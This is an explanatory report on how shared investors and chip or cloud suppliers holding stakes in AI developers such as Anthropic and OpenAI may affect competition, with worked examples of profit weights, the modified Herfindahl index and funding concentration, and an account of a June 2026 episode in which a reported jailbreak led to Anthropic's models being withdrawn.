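A supplier can invest in a developer on the understanding that the developer will spend heavily on the supplier's chips or cloud services. The supplier then earns money from both its shares and its sales. It may give up its voting rights, but the developer comes to depend on it, and rules about share ownership don't measure that dependence.

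The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, studied Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic. According to Jing, a lawyer who worked on the inquiry, the FTC found that the money was tied in practice to spending on the investor's own cloud. Smaller cloud companies may offer equally good services, but they lack the capital to make such deals. OpenAI once threatened antitrust action over cloud requirements it considered too restrictive. It has since signed a cloud deal with Amazon, so a developer that several suppliers want as a customer can apparently loosen such requirements.

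Anthropic's agreement with Amazon is much harder to leave than an ordinary supply contract. Mint reports that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion, about six times what Amazon has invested, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach.

Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion in further financing, in instalments of $5 billion that depend on computing milestones. Mint reports that Anthropic must meet these milestones, while Cape Fear Advisors, citing Amazon's quarterly report, describes them as Amazon's own deliveries of computing power. If Cape Fear Advisors is right, when Anthropic can draw on the money depends partly on how quickly Amazon builds data centres.

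### Are suppliers passive investors?

Amazon and Google are passive investors in Anthropic if judged by votes alone, but their commercial roles make "passive" hard to defend. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic states in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that this creates conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses Anthropic wants as customers, and Amazon has its own Nova models. The equivalent in the ferry example would be for Strait to own non-voting shares in Harbour, sell it fuel and run the website where passengers book Harbour's tickets.

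The cloud companies can see a good deal of Anthropic's business. According to the prospectus, their marketplaces give them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", and they may learn things about Anthropic's operations that help their own competing products. Jing argues that a computing supplier necessarily has access to information about how much capacity a customer uses, when it trains its models, how it designs them and its research priorities. The first two are hard to hide from whoever runs the machines. The claim about design and research is probably too broad, because the supplier's access to that information depends on how well the customer protects its data.

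A supplier can also decide who gets scarce computing power first. The prospectus warns that cloud providers may put their own needs, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested", ahead of Anthropic's. Amazon, for example, holds a stake in OpenAI.

These warnings are not evidence of misconduct, since lawyers list whatever might go wrong in a prospectus, partly to protect the company if shareholders later sue. Jing worries that Nvidia could favour the developers it partly owns when it allocates chips, but notes that no public evidence suggests it has done so. Still, Anthropic's warnings are specific and describe the same problem that critics do. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry when she led the agency, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

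A supplier can have this kind of power without owning any shares. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to a $45 billion deal for computing from SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models. SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic, so an ownership cap would not affect the deal. Jing warns that SpaceX could learn about Anthropic's plans through the deal, or gain leverage by letting the service deteriorate.

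### Amazon's call to the White House

In June 2026, a conversation between Amazon's chief executive and US officials led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's best models within about a day. *The week that changed AI*, a Fortune article by Nolan and Sebastian Herrera (2026), reconstructs what happened.

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Amazon researchers testing it found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

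The next day the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. The department then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic understood this as an effective ban and took its most powerful models off the market.

Jassy achieved this without using any right as a shareholder, so the episode shows that an investor without votes can greatly affect a developer. The administration may have needed little persuading, though, because it was already in a dispute with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract. The episode doesn't show that Amazon was trying to harm a competitor. Amazon had much to lose from any damage to Anthropic, and Jassy's warning covered other developers too. But the claim that the subject came up by chance rests on two people familiar with Amazon, who may have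 wanted to present the company well.

It is also unclear whether owning shares made a difference. Amazon's researchers were testing a model that was already on sale, and Jassy could reach senior officials because he runs one of the country's largest companies. Officials may have taken his warning more seriously because Amazon had money at stake, but a cap on Amazon's holding would not have stopped him from giving it.

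### Information barriers

Companies usually handle conflicts like these with an information barrier, a set of rules that keeps one part of a company from seeing another part's information. At a cloud company, the staff who run Anthropic's servers and handle its contracts would work separately from those who build competing models. Each group would have its own files and systems, staff would sign confidentiality agreements, and the company would record who opened what. Venture capital firms use a simpler version, assigning different partners to competing investments.

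Such barriers work best between people who have no need to talk to each other, and they are weakest at the top of a company. Whoever divides chips between Anthropic and Amazon's own model teams needs to know what both want. Amazon had not promised to keep the Fable 5 jailbreak from its executives, but the case shows how fast important news can reach them. Jassy was discussing it with the White House two days after the model's release.

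People also change jobs. An engineer who moves from the cloud business to the Nova team can leave every document behind and still remember when Anthropic began using far more computing power. A company can impose a waiting period before such moves, but it can't stop people from using what they remember, which they often do without noticing.

Breaches are hard to prove, since two developers may launch similar products or cut prices at the same time for innocent reasons. The developer may also be reluctant to complain. Anthropic needs Amazon to deliver computing power on time, so suing over a suspected leak would be a serious step. An outside auditor with access to both sides' records could help detect breaches, but the developer would still depend on its investor.

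Even an information barrier that never leaked would not change the investor's financial interest. An Amazon executive who had seen none of Anthropic's plans would still know that Amazon owned part of the company.

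## How could a shared investor change the way rivals compete?

A company that owns part of a rival collects some of the rival's profits, so it loses less when one of its own customers leaves for that rival. Economists worked out this effect in the 1980s and 1990s. An investor that owns part of two competitors but runs neither is harder to analyze, because it can change what they do only if their managers take account of its wishes.

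### When one rival owns part of another

Suppose firm A owns a share *b* of its rival B. Without the stake, A would choose the price that earned it the most profit. With the stake, A does best by choosing the price that maximises

A's own profit + *b* × B's profit.

Suppose company A owns 13.4% of its rival B, the same share that Google owns of Anthropic. A raises its price and loses some sales. If 40% of the lost customers go to B, and B makes a margin of $50 on each, A recovers an average of 0.134 × 0.40 × $50 = $2.68 through its stake for every sale it loses. A therefore has less reason to keep its price down.

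The 40% and the $50 are only illustrations. If most of the lost customers went to a third company and only 10% chose B, A would recover 67 cents. With 40% again choosing B, A would recover $4.72 if it owned 23.6% of B, the share of Anthropic that Amazon would own after converting all its notes. If A bought all of B, it would recover $20, so a stake of this size has a much weaker effect than a merger.

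A responds as if each customer cost $2.68 more to serve. Companies usually pass on only part of a cost increase. If A's demand curve is a straight line and B's price stays the same, A would raise its price by half that amount, or $1.34. B might then raise its own price slightly, because A is now a less attractive alternative.

A firm that holds non-voting stock in a rival still has a reason to compete less hard against it, because the firm needs no vote at the rival to set its own prices. Google's stake in Anthropic therefore gives Google, but not Anthropic, a reason to compete less hard against the other. Convertible notes whose value follows the share price, such as Amazon's, have the same effect.

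The argument's weak point is its assumption that a company acts as one person. If the managers who price Google's Gemini models get bonuses for Gemini's sales, they will compete for every customer, even if their parent company owns part of a rival. Head office would have to tell them to hold back or change their bonuses. It may not do that for $2.68 a customer, but it might if the rival were large and the stake grew.

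### When one investor owns part of both

A fund with shares in A and B does not set prices at either company. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) sets out the framework that most economists use for this case. It starts from the idea that a firm's owners may want different things. An owner with shares only in A wants A to earn as much as it can, while an owner with shares in both wants A to avoid taking profit from B.

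The managers of A have to strike a balance. In the framework, they maximise a weighted average of what each owner earns from all its holdings in the market. The weight on an owner is its *control weight*, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for its influence over A, and the weights of all A's owners add up to 1. So A's managers maximise the sum, over all owners, of

control weight at A × (share of A × A's profit + share of B × B's profit).

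Dividing that sum by everything that multiplies A's profit gives a shorter expression for the same goal:

A's own profit + κ × B's profit.

The *profit weight* κ (kappa) is how much A's managers count a dollar of B's profit relative to a dollar of A's. A behaves as though it shared no owners with B when κ is 0, and as though the two had merged when κ is 1. The formula is the same as for a cross-holding, with κ in place of *b*, so a κ of 0.134 would also make A recover $2.68 on each lost sale.

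In the ferry example, the pension fund owns 10% of each company and would like Harbour's managers to use a κ of 1. Lund, who owns shares only in Harbour, would like them to use 0. An investor with a larger stake in the rival may want a κ above 1. Amazon's percentage stake in Anthropic is about eight times its stake in OpenAI. If OpenAI's managers considered only Amazon's interests, they would value a dollar of Anthropic's profit at about eight dollars of OpenAI's. OpenAI's other owners would be unlikely to accept that, which is why the control weights matter so much.

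Nobody knows how to set those weights. Daniel O'Brien, one of the framework's two inventors, writes in an essay in Competition Policy International's *Common Ownership Revisited* (2019) that economists have no tested theory of how shares turn into control when owners disagree, and that many studies simply assume an owner's control weight equals its percentage of the shares. He and Salop had offered that assumption only as a convenience. Oddly, it implies that a fund with 1% of a company has almost complete control if millions of small savers own the rest. Under the same assumption, if that fund owned 1% of every competitor, the whole industry would behave as a monopoly.

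The assumption would be wrong at Anthropic because Amazon and Google have no votes there. If control came only from votes, both companies would have a control weight of zero and their holdings would not affect Anthropic's conduct. Any influence they have over Anthropic must come from something other than votes.

### Votes, pay, talks and money

Shared investors influence firms most visibly by voting. In 2015 the investment fund Trian, DuPont's fifth-largest shareholder, tried to replace the chemical company's managers with people who would compete harder against Monsanto, its main rival. Trian had no significant stake in Monsanto. DuPont's four largest shareholders (Vanguard, BlackRock, State Street and Capital Research) cast the decisive votes against Trian, and their stake in Monsanto was worth about twice their stake in DuPont. The law professor John Kirkwood retells this account by the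 legal scholar Einer Elhauge in The Sling's *The Antitrust Agencies Should Take a More Muscular Approach to Common Ownership*. The case shows that shared investors can decide such a contest, but their motive is less clear, because large funds may back existing managers they think are doing a good job.

Owners can also influence managers through pay. A chief executive who earns a bonus for beating rivals gains by taking their customers, but one whose bonus depends on the whole industry's profits loses from a price war. In *Horizontal Shareholding and Antitrust Policy*, Scott Morton and Hovenkamp list this as one of several possible channels. The drawback for the investor is that managers whose pay depends less on their own firm's results have less reason to run it well.

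Most contact between large funds and companies happens in private conversation. According to Scott Morton and Hovenkamp, BlackRock said it had engaged with roughly 1,500 companies in 2012 and typically voted against managers only when talks had failed. *A Proposal to Limit the Anti-Competitive Power of Institutional Investors* (Posner, Scott Morton and Weyl, 2017) quotes Vanguard as reporting more than 800 such engagements in a year. A fund could use these meetings to ask for fewer discounts or less new capacity. But the reasons Vanguard gave for its meetings were mostly upcoming votes, events that might move the share price and worries about how a company was run, so most of the discussions may not have touched on prices.

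An investor may have more power when a company needs new money. Kirkwood suggests that actively managed funds could sell their shares when a firm starts competing aggressively for its rivals' customers. One such sale has little effect on a listed company with many willing buyers. But a private developer that loses billions of dollars a quarter, as OpenAI does, must keep persuading investors to fund another year of operations. Backers who also owned part of Anthropic could refuse to fund a planned price war, or invest only if OpenAI dropped it.

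This threat works only if other investors don't step in. OpenAI and Anthropic each have hundreds of backers, and a fund that declined to invest could be replaced by SoftBank or another investor with no known stake in the rival. So far the shared investors have funded heavy spending at both companies, so they do not appear to be restraining competition by withholding money.

The last channel requires no action by the investor. A demanding owner with shares in only one firm would push it to cut prices or build capacity when doing so was profitable, but a shared investor can fail to push. Scott Morton and Hovenkamp think this is the easiest method. It matters most in a company whose managers wouldn't compete hard without pressure from owners. Founders who are trying to build the world's most capable AI system may need little of that pressure.

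A shared investor might also help rivals collude, that is, agree openly or tacitly to keep prices up. It could carry messages between them and notice when one cheats. But common ownership can also make a cartel less stable, as the law professor Menesh Patel explains in the collection from Competition Policy International. Firms deter cheating by threatening a price war. If common ownership has already made them reluctant to undercut each other, a firm that cheats still earns a fair profit during the price war, so the threat deters it less. The overall effect therefore depends on the market.

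### Would anyone act on the incentive?

Many lawyers and economists doubt that any of this happens, because managers answer to their own firm. O'Brien points out that directors of a US company have a legal duty to that company and to its owners' interest in it, and should therefore ignore what those owners hold elsewhere. Most managers are also paid partly in their own company's stock, so they would lose money by letting a customer go to a rival, even if a large shareholder gained.

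One argument is that an owner with no stake in the rivals may not object if the firm competes less, since higher prices help every firm's owners. O'Brien replies that this is true only if all the firms hold back together, as in a cartel. When the others hold back, an owner with shares in just one firm wants that firm to undercut them.

O'Brien adds that an outsider could profit by buying a block of shares in a firm that was competing less aggressively and persuading its managers to cut prices, so that the firm took business from its rivals. Economists call this the market for corporate control. This check can't work on Anthropic, whose voting structure keeps outside shareholders from taking control. But the same structure also protects Anthropic from shared investors who might want it to compete less, so the lack of this check may not matter much.

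The other half of the objection is that investors may gain too little to make the effort worthwhile. In *The Strategies of Anticompetitive Common Ownership*, Hemphill and Kahan argue that fund managers have much weaker incentives than most writers on common ownership assume. Suppose softer competition adds $10 billion to the combined value of two firms, and an index fund owns 5% of each. The savers in the fund gain $500 million. If the fund charges them 0.05% a year, its manager collects an extra $250,000 a year, a small reward for something that could end in a lawsuit or a scandal. Hemphill and Kahan also think these institutions are badly organised for the work, since they would have to form a view on a particular firm's prices, pass it on and check that the firm's managers complied.

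Kirkwood replies that the costs may be just as small, since a fund pays no more to vote against a director who favours aggressive competition than to vote for one. Posner and colleagues instead argue that if large funds only check a few standard points, such as whether one person is both chair and chief executive, they can't soften competition. But they also do little useful supervision, so limiting their stake in any one company would not reduce it.

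The objection about weak incentives applies much more to index funds than to the main shared investors in AI. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia invest their own money and keep all the profits. Venture capital firms commonly keep about a fifth of the profits on their investments. If softer competition added $500 million to a venture fund's profits, the firm could earn about $100 million, compared with the index manager's $250,000 a year. These investors also follow a handful of companies closely, so they could more easily form a view on strategy.

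Hemphill and Kahan find one mechanism, which they call *selective omission*, both plausible and consistent with the existing evidence. The investor presses a firm for changes that would benefit both the firm and the investor's other holdings, but keeps quiet about changes that would help the firm at a rival's expense. For example, a fund with shares in two airlines might urge both to cut waste but say nothing to either about adding cheap flights on the other's routes. No manager has to betray the firm, and the investor doesn't have to ask for anything improper. Such silence leaves little evidence, so a regulator would struggle to prove it.

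*How* common ownership softens competition is therefore still an open question, even among people who are sure that it does. Scott Morton and Hovenkamp accept that the mechanism is uncertain and suggest that it may differ between industries. *The Causal Mechanisms of Horizontal Shareholding* (2019), a reply to Hemphill and Kahan, argues that authorities with evidence of the effect need not wait for definitive proof of the mechanism. That is reasonable if the evidence is strong, but if it is only a correlation, the lack of a convincing mechanism is a good reason to look for another cause.

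### Innovation

Frontier AI developers compete on model quality as well as price, and ownership can change how hard they try. Suppose A and B race to make a discovery worth *V* to the winner and nothing to the loser. Without a stake in B, A gains *V* by winning. If A owns a share *b* of B, it still receives *bV* when B wins, so winning is worth only (1 − *b*)*V* more to A than losing. With a prize of $10 billion and a stake of 13.4%, the gain falls to $8.66 billion. If the loser still earned a smaller amount *L*, A's gain would be (1 − *b*)(*V* − *L*), so the stake would reduce it by the same proportion.

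A fund with equal stakes in two rival firms doesn't care which one wins. It might prefer that they avoid duplicating research, and in some industries that would save money without much harm. It might also want a slower race, which some people would welcome in AI because it could lower the risk of accidents.

The effect on the rival can also be the opposite. *Partial Cross Ownership and Innovation* (Shelegia and Spiegel, 2023) models two firms that sell identical products and each invest in a project that will either cut the firm's costs to zero or fail. A firm makes money only if it succeeds alone, because if both succeed or both fail, competition drives the price down to cost.

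If A fails and B succeeds, A still has a cost of $100 per customer, but it owns a share *b* of B. A could undercut B's price *p* and earn *p* − $100 on each customer, or let B serve everyone and collect *b* × *p* per customer through its stake. A earns more by letting B win as long as *p* is below $100/(1 − *b*). B can therefore charge about $115 if A owns 13.4% of it, compared with at most $100 if A owns none. This makes success more valuable to B, so B invests more, while A invests less because it still earns something when B wins.

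Even a modest stake can matter in this model. Suppose each firm would succeed a third of the time if neither owned a stake in the other, and every customer buys one unit and would pay at least $115 for it. Shelegia and Spiegel's formulas then give A a 25% chance of success and B a 43% chance. The chance that at least one firm succeeds rises from 56% without the stake to 57% with it. But customers pay about $94 on average, up from $89, mainly because B succeeds alone more often and charges more when it does.

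Shelegia and Spiegel find that when two rivals own stakes in each other, raising the smaller stake can help consumers if innovation is cheap relative to its benefits. But their model leaves out features that matter in AI, including research by one firm that helps the other.

Such spillovers are the main reason to think that common ownership could encourage research. A firm usually ignores the benefits its discoveries bring to competitors, but a shared investor does not. Suppose a project costs $100 million, would earn the firm $80 million and would save a rival $40 million. A firm that considers only its own profit would reject the project. A firm with a κ above 0.5 would go ahead, because it counts more than $20 million of the rival's saving as its own.

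López and Vives (2019), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, worked out when this benefit outweighs the weaker rivalry, using a model in which firms choose how much to produce and how much to spend on cutting their costs. More overlap in ownership raises both research and output when spillovers are high enough, and reduces both when spillovers are low. In between, firms do more research and become more efficient, but they produce less. These results hold for most ordinary demand curves.

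It is hard to say where frontier AI falls on this scale. Researchers who move between developers take ideas with them, and competitors can study any model on sale, so spillovers may be high. But developers keep many training methods secret, and a rival without enough computing power can't use a method even if it learns it. Spillovers probably also differ between kinds of research, so common ownership could encourage some projects and discourage others within the same company.

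### Suppliers that own part of their customers

A supplier with a stake in a developer has less reason to charge it a high price than a supplier with no stake. If Amazon charges Anthropic an extra dollar, it collects the dollar but loses up to 23.6 cents through its shares and notes, so its net gain could be as low as about 76 cents. O'Brien makes the same point about an investor who owns two firms with complementary products.

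Developers in which the chip supplier has no stake may lose out when chips are scarce. Nvidia owns an estimated 4% of OpenAI and 2.6% of Anthropic. If a batch of chips would add $10 billion to the value of whichever developer received it, Nvidia would gain about $400 million on top of the sale price by supplying OpenAI, or $260 million by supplying Anthropic. It would gain only the sale price from a developer in which it had no stake. Jing worries in particular about universities and non-profit groups such as the Allen Institute for AI, which build open models and have no large investor to supply them.

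During a shortage, favouritism costs a supplier very little, because another customer will buy whatever it refuses to sell to the first. Once chips are plentiful, each refused order is a lost sale, and the lost profit may exceed any gain on the supplier's shares in the developer it favours. Nvidia also has a long-term reason to keep many developers in business, since two or three giant customers could bargain down its prices or switch to their own chips. Jing goes too far in arguing that Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would *require* it to favour the companies it holds shares in, because favouritism might well lose those shareholders money.

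Supply contracts can also soften competition, even when no shareholding is involved. Jing suggests that SpaceX may avoid competing directly with Anthropic because Anthropic pays it so much for computing power. Cloud companies have a similar incentive because they earn marketplace fees of about 16 cents per dollar of Claude sales.

If Google is firm A and Anthropic is firm B in the earlier example, and each customer who switches spends $100 on Claude through Google's marketplace, Google would receive $16 in fees from each one. Because 40% of its lost customers switch, Google would collect an average of $6.40 in fees for every sale it loses, before the cost of running the marketplace. A cap that forced Google to sell its Anthropic shares would remove the $2.68 it gains from the shares but not the $6.40 in fees.

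## How is overlap in ownership measured?

The simplest measure is the number of investors that two companies share. PitchBook counts at least 95 for OpenAI and Anthropic. A study by He and Huang, cited in *Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2020), counted only investors that owned at least 5% of both firms. No known investor owns that much of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

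### Counting names and dollars

Listing the investors that two developers share ignores the size of each stake. Setting a 5% threshold for the stake in each developer excludes Microsoft, which owns 24% of OpenAI but only about 1% of Anthropic. Neither method shows which investors have voting rights.

Counts also go out of date. *Antitrust For Institutional Investors* (Rock and Rubinfeld, 2017) reports that T. Rowe Price, a fund manager, cut its stake in Southwest Airlines from 5.3% to 1.26% between early 2013 and the end of 2016, while Berkshire Hathaway built a stake of about 7%. A tally of everyone who has ever invested would miss T. Rowe Price's reduction.

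Another simple measure is the share of a funding round that comes from investors in rivals. For Anthropic's $26 billion private sale, Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* lists $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, $2.5 billion from AMD, $1 billion each from Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft, and $500 million from TSMC's investment arm. Nvidia and Microsoft, which own part of OpenAI, supplied 42% of the money. The share rises to 81% if Google's stake in SpaceX counts, and to 83% with TSMC, whose board has approved an investment of up to $500 million in OpenAI.

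Counting deals instead of dollars can make an industry's funding look widely spread. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. Its investment network contains 2,020 companies, with ties about as concentrated as they would be among 83 equally active companies. But the network counts a $10 billion purchase by Nvidia as one tie, the same as a small investment by a venture fund. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies, for example by revenue, would show more concentration.

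### The formulas

Economists usually start from the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index* (HHI), which measures how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares, in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and two equal firms score 50² + 50² = 5,000. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so a hundred tiny firms barely affect the total.

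The HHI treats every firm as independent of the others. To allow for shared investors, a researcher first works out κ, the weight that firm A's managers put on firm B's profit. It is a ratio of two sums over all of A's owners:

κ(A→B) = sum of (owner's control weight at A × owner's share of B) ÷ sum of (owner's control weight at A × owner's share of A).

The numerator is large when the people who control A also own much of B, and the denominator is large when they own much of A. Doubling every control weight doesn't change the ratio, because the factor of two cancels.

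The weights can differ between the two directions. *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026), a paper on lithium, gives an example in which two investors each own half of one refiner, and one of them also owns all of a second refiner. If control is proportional to shareholdings, the first refiner has a κ of 1 toward the second, while the second has a κ of 0.5 toward the first.

The *MHHI delta* then combines the profit weights with market shares. For each firm, it takes κ toward each rival, multiplies it by both firms' market shares and adds up the results:

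MHHI delta = sum of κ(A→B) × s_A × s_B, over every pair of firms in both directions.

Adding the delta to the ordinary HHI gives the modified index, or MHHI.

### One example, four answers

Suppose two firms each have half the market. One investor owns 10% of both, each firm has its own founder with 20%, and small savers own the rest. Suppose also that control is proportional to shares, as most studies assume. The numerator of κ is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the denominator is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, since the savers' squared stakes are negligible. So κ is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. The delta counts the pair of firms once in each direction, so it is 2 × 0.2 × 50 × 50 = 1,000.

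If the founders sell their shares to small savers, the denominator falls to 0.01 and κ rises to 1. That is the value for a monopoly, although the shared investor still owns only a tenth of each firm. If the founders instead keep their shares and the shared investor's stake becomes non-voting, κ falls to 0, assuming control is measured by votes.

| Case | κ | MHHI delta | MHHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders with 20%, control follows shares | 0.2 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
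| No founders | 1 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Founders with 20%, shared stake has no votes | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Founders with 20%, control follows the cube of each share | 0.06 | 294 | 5,294 |

The last row uses one of several rules that Backus and colleagues tried for giving large owners more influence. They found that the choice of rule had little effect on average κ among big US companies by 2017, but it matters a lot here, where a founder owns twice as much as the shared investor.

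The investor's financial interest is the same in all four rows, so the index depends heavily on what the researcher assumes about control. Backus and colleagues point out that market data can't show which assumption is right, because an industry usually has thousands of investors and only a handful of firms. Many different sets of control weights would produce the same κ.

Rock and Rubinfeld make a similar point with four equal airlines and two funds that each own 10% of every airline. They get a delta of 0, 125 or 750, depending on how much the airlines' managers care about the funds' other holdings. The 125 is 0.2 × 25 × 25, the result for a single airline with a passive 20% stake in one other. Even this range is too narrow, because if control is proportional to shares and all the other shareholders are small, the general formula gives a κ of 1 for all twelve ordered pairs of airlines and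 a delta of 7,500.

A direct cross-holding avoids much of this difficulty because its effect doesn't depend on votes. If Google and Anthropic each had half of a market, Google's 13.4% stake would add 0.134 × 50 × 50 = 335 points.

### Is proportional control realistic?

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, in *Common Ownership in America*, calculated κ for pairs of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, assuming proportional control. The average rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. Taken literally, the results imply that by 2017 more than a tenth of these companies had such a high κ toward another firm that they would willingly transfer profits to it. Backus and colleagues consider this unrealistic and conclude that the assumption about control is probably wrong.

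They also show that κ measures more than overlap. With proportional control, it equals the similarity of the two firms' lists of owners multiplied by

√(investor HHI of B ÷ investor HHI of A).

The investor HHI is the sum of squared ownership stakes in one firm. A company with many small owners has a lower investor HHI, and therefore a higher κ, than one with a few large owners, even if their owners are equally similar to the rival's. Differences in investor HHI account for 31% to 45% of the variation in κ across the S&P 500, depending on the comparison.

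Backus and colleagues left out companies with a controlling shareholder or special classes of stock, including Alphabet and Facebook, because shareholdings are a poor guide to who controls such companies. The same criteria would exclude Anthropic, because its founders hold a majority and it has non-voting stock.

### What the MHHI delta adds

The modified index comes from the Cournot model, in which firms sell the same product and choose how much to make. In that model, the average profit margin, weighted by market share, equals the MHHI (on a scale from 0 to 1) divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 2, two equal firms without shared investors earn a margin of 0.5/2, or 25%. With the same elasticity, the margin is 30% in the first row of the table and 50% without the founders.

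If firms instead sell different products and set prices, the MHHI may be unrelated to what customers pay. A better measure is the amount a firm recovers on each lost customer, which was $2.68 in the earlier example of a 13.4% stake and would be $4 with a κ of 0.2. This measure suits AI developers better because Claude and ChatGPT are not identical and each company sets its own prices. The Cournot model still has some merit here, since Rock and Rubinfeld think it is useful for decisions about output and capacity, and AI developers book computing power a year or more ahead.

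The legal scholar Einer Elhauge has proposed that US authorities investigate share purchases that create a delta above 200 in a market with an MHHI above 2,500 (Lambert and Sykuta, 2019, *Are the Remedies for the Common Ownership Problem Worse Than the Disease?*). In the example with founders, a shared investor would reach a delta of 200 with about 4.1% of each firm. This is close to the EU's 5% limit for credit rating agencies, but an investor can check whether it is under the 5% limit without knowing anyone else's holdings.

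Lambert and Sykuta object that an investor can cross such a threshold without buying any shares. If one founder in the example cut a 20% stake to 10% by selling to small savers, that firm's κ would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 and the delta from 1,000 to 1,750. Changes in market shares have similar effects. To stay within the law, a fund would have to recalculate the index almost daily, using other investors' trades.

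### How concentrated is the money?

A developer can also depend on a few investors who own nothing else in the industry. If two investors each supply half of one developer's money and a different pair does the same for its rival, both developers have concentrated funding but no shared investors. *A Unified Theory of Ownership Concentration, Overlap, and Dependence* (2026) treats these properties separately because a single total doesn't show who owns what.

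The HHI can be applied to funding by replacing each firm's share of the market with each investor's share of the money. For Anthropic's private sale, the sums reported in Financial Express give an HHI of about 3,100, as if a little over three investors had contributed equally. Google and Nvidia supplied 77% of the money. Asianet Newsable's *Google, Nvidia, AMD And Others To Invest $26B In Anthropic Alongside IPO* reports that the filing did not specify how much each company would buy. However, Mascarenhas and Lipschultz confirm Nvidia's $10 billion in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, and Lichtenberg reports roughly the same amount for Google. The other five investors split $6 billion, so the HHI would be above 3,000 however they divided it.

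The private sale was only part of the $119.5 billion Anthropic raised in November. Measured against that total, the same seven investors contribute just 147 points, and Google and Nvidia together supplied 17% of the money. The remaining points depend on how the banks allocated the public offering, which they have not published. Anyone who quotes a figure for funding concentration should therefore say whether it covers one sale, one year or the company's whole history.

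An investor's ownership stake can differ from its share of the money raised, because money invested early buys more shares than the same amount invested later. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO: AI firm prices shares at $83*. Amazon supplied roughly 13% of that and Google roughly 16%, yet Amazon now owns the larger stake.

Public data are enough to bound Anthropic's investor HHI. Amazon's 14.6% and Google's 13.4% contribute 393 points, and the seven founders, with just under 2% each, add about 23. The other investors own about 59% in total, and each has less than 5%, so they add at most 5 × 59, or about 296. The total is therefore between about 416 and 712. In the S&P 500, the median in 2017 was about 250 and only one company in twenty exceeded 500, although those figures count only institutional investors. If Amazon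 converted its remaining notes, its stake and Google's would together contribute about 700.

These limits also allow a rough estimate of κ, because its denominator is the investor HHI when control is proportional to shares. The numerator is the sum of each shared investor's percentage of Anthropic times its percentage of OpenAI. Amazon contributes 14.6 × 1.8, or about 26. On the early 2026 estimates of their stakes, Nvidia contributes 10 and Microsoft 31, more than Amazon even though Microsoft owns only about 1% of Anthropic. The total is about 68, so Anthropic's κ toward OpenAI would be between 0.10 and 0.16, plus a little for the venture funds.

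OpenAI's κ toward Anthropic would be lower. Microsoft and SoftBank alone give OpenAI an investor HHI of about 745, counting the 13% that SoftBank expects to hold, so κ would be at most about 0.09 before adding the venture funds.

If control is instead measured by votes, the founders' majority brings Anthropic's κ close to zero, which is probably more accurate for ordinary pricing decisions.

### What the data leave out

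OpenAI is private, so outsiders can't compile a full list of its owners. The Philadelphia Inquirer names Google among the companies with stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but doesn't give the size of the OpenAI stake. Each 1% of OpenAI that Google owned would raise Anthropic's κ by 0.02 or 0.03, because Google's stake in Anthropic is so large.

Listing a company publicly reveals only some of its investors' stakes. Anthropic's public offering revealed the size of Amazon's and Google's stakes, as the headline of Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026) said it would, but not those of the venture funds, which all fall below the 5% disclosure threshold.

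For listed shares, researchers rely on the quarterly reports that US investment managers with more than $100 million must file. These reports don't separate bets on a rising share price from bets on a falling one, and they often don't make clear who can vote the shares. For example, Rock and Rubinfeld found that Vanguard's management company can sell the shares in Southwest, but the individual funds vote them. The data can also be wrong. Backus and colleagues collected the filings themselves after finding gaps in a widely used commercial database, and they report that relying on the database alone would have led them to different conclusions.

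Pooled investment vehicles also hide overlap, because each vehicle counts as one owner even if half of its investors also own part of OpenAI. Just before Anthropic's shares began trading, some early investors were marketing their stakes through such vehicles, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz. Others were offering new backers parts of their allocation in the public offering.

Press reports of investments can also mix promises with payments. Cen and colleagues note that in February 2026 one outlet described a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, while another reported a deal for roughly $20 billion. Siegler later put the figure at $30 billion. Google's purchase in Anthropic's private sale fulfilled part of an earlier commitment, according to the filing quoted in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO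 Round*. Adding the purchase to the commitment would therefore count $10 billion twice.

Market shares are no easier to measure. From July to September 2026, Anthropic took in about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, which would give them 63% and 37% of the market if they were the only two companies in it. But Reuters reports that Anthropic counts marketplace sales in full and records the cloud companies' fees as an expense, so a developer that counted only its own part of such sales would report less revenue from the same sales. Google's share is even harder to estimate because many people use Gemini inside products they already had.

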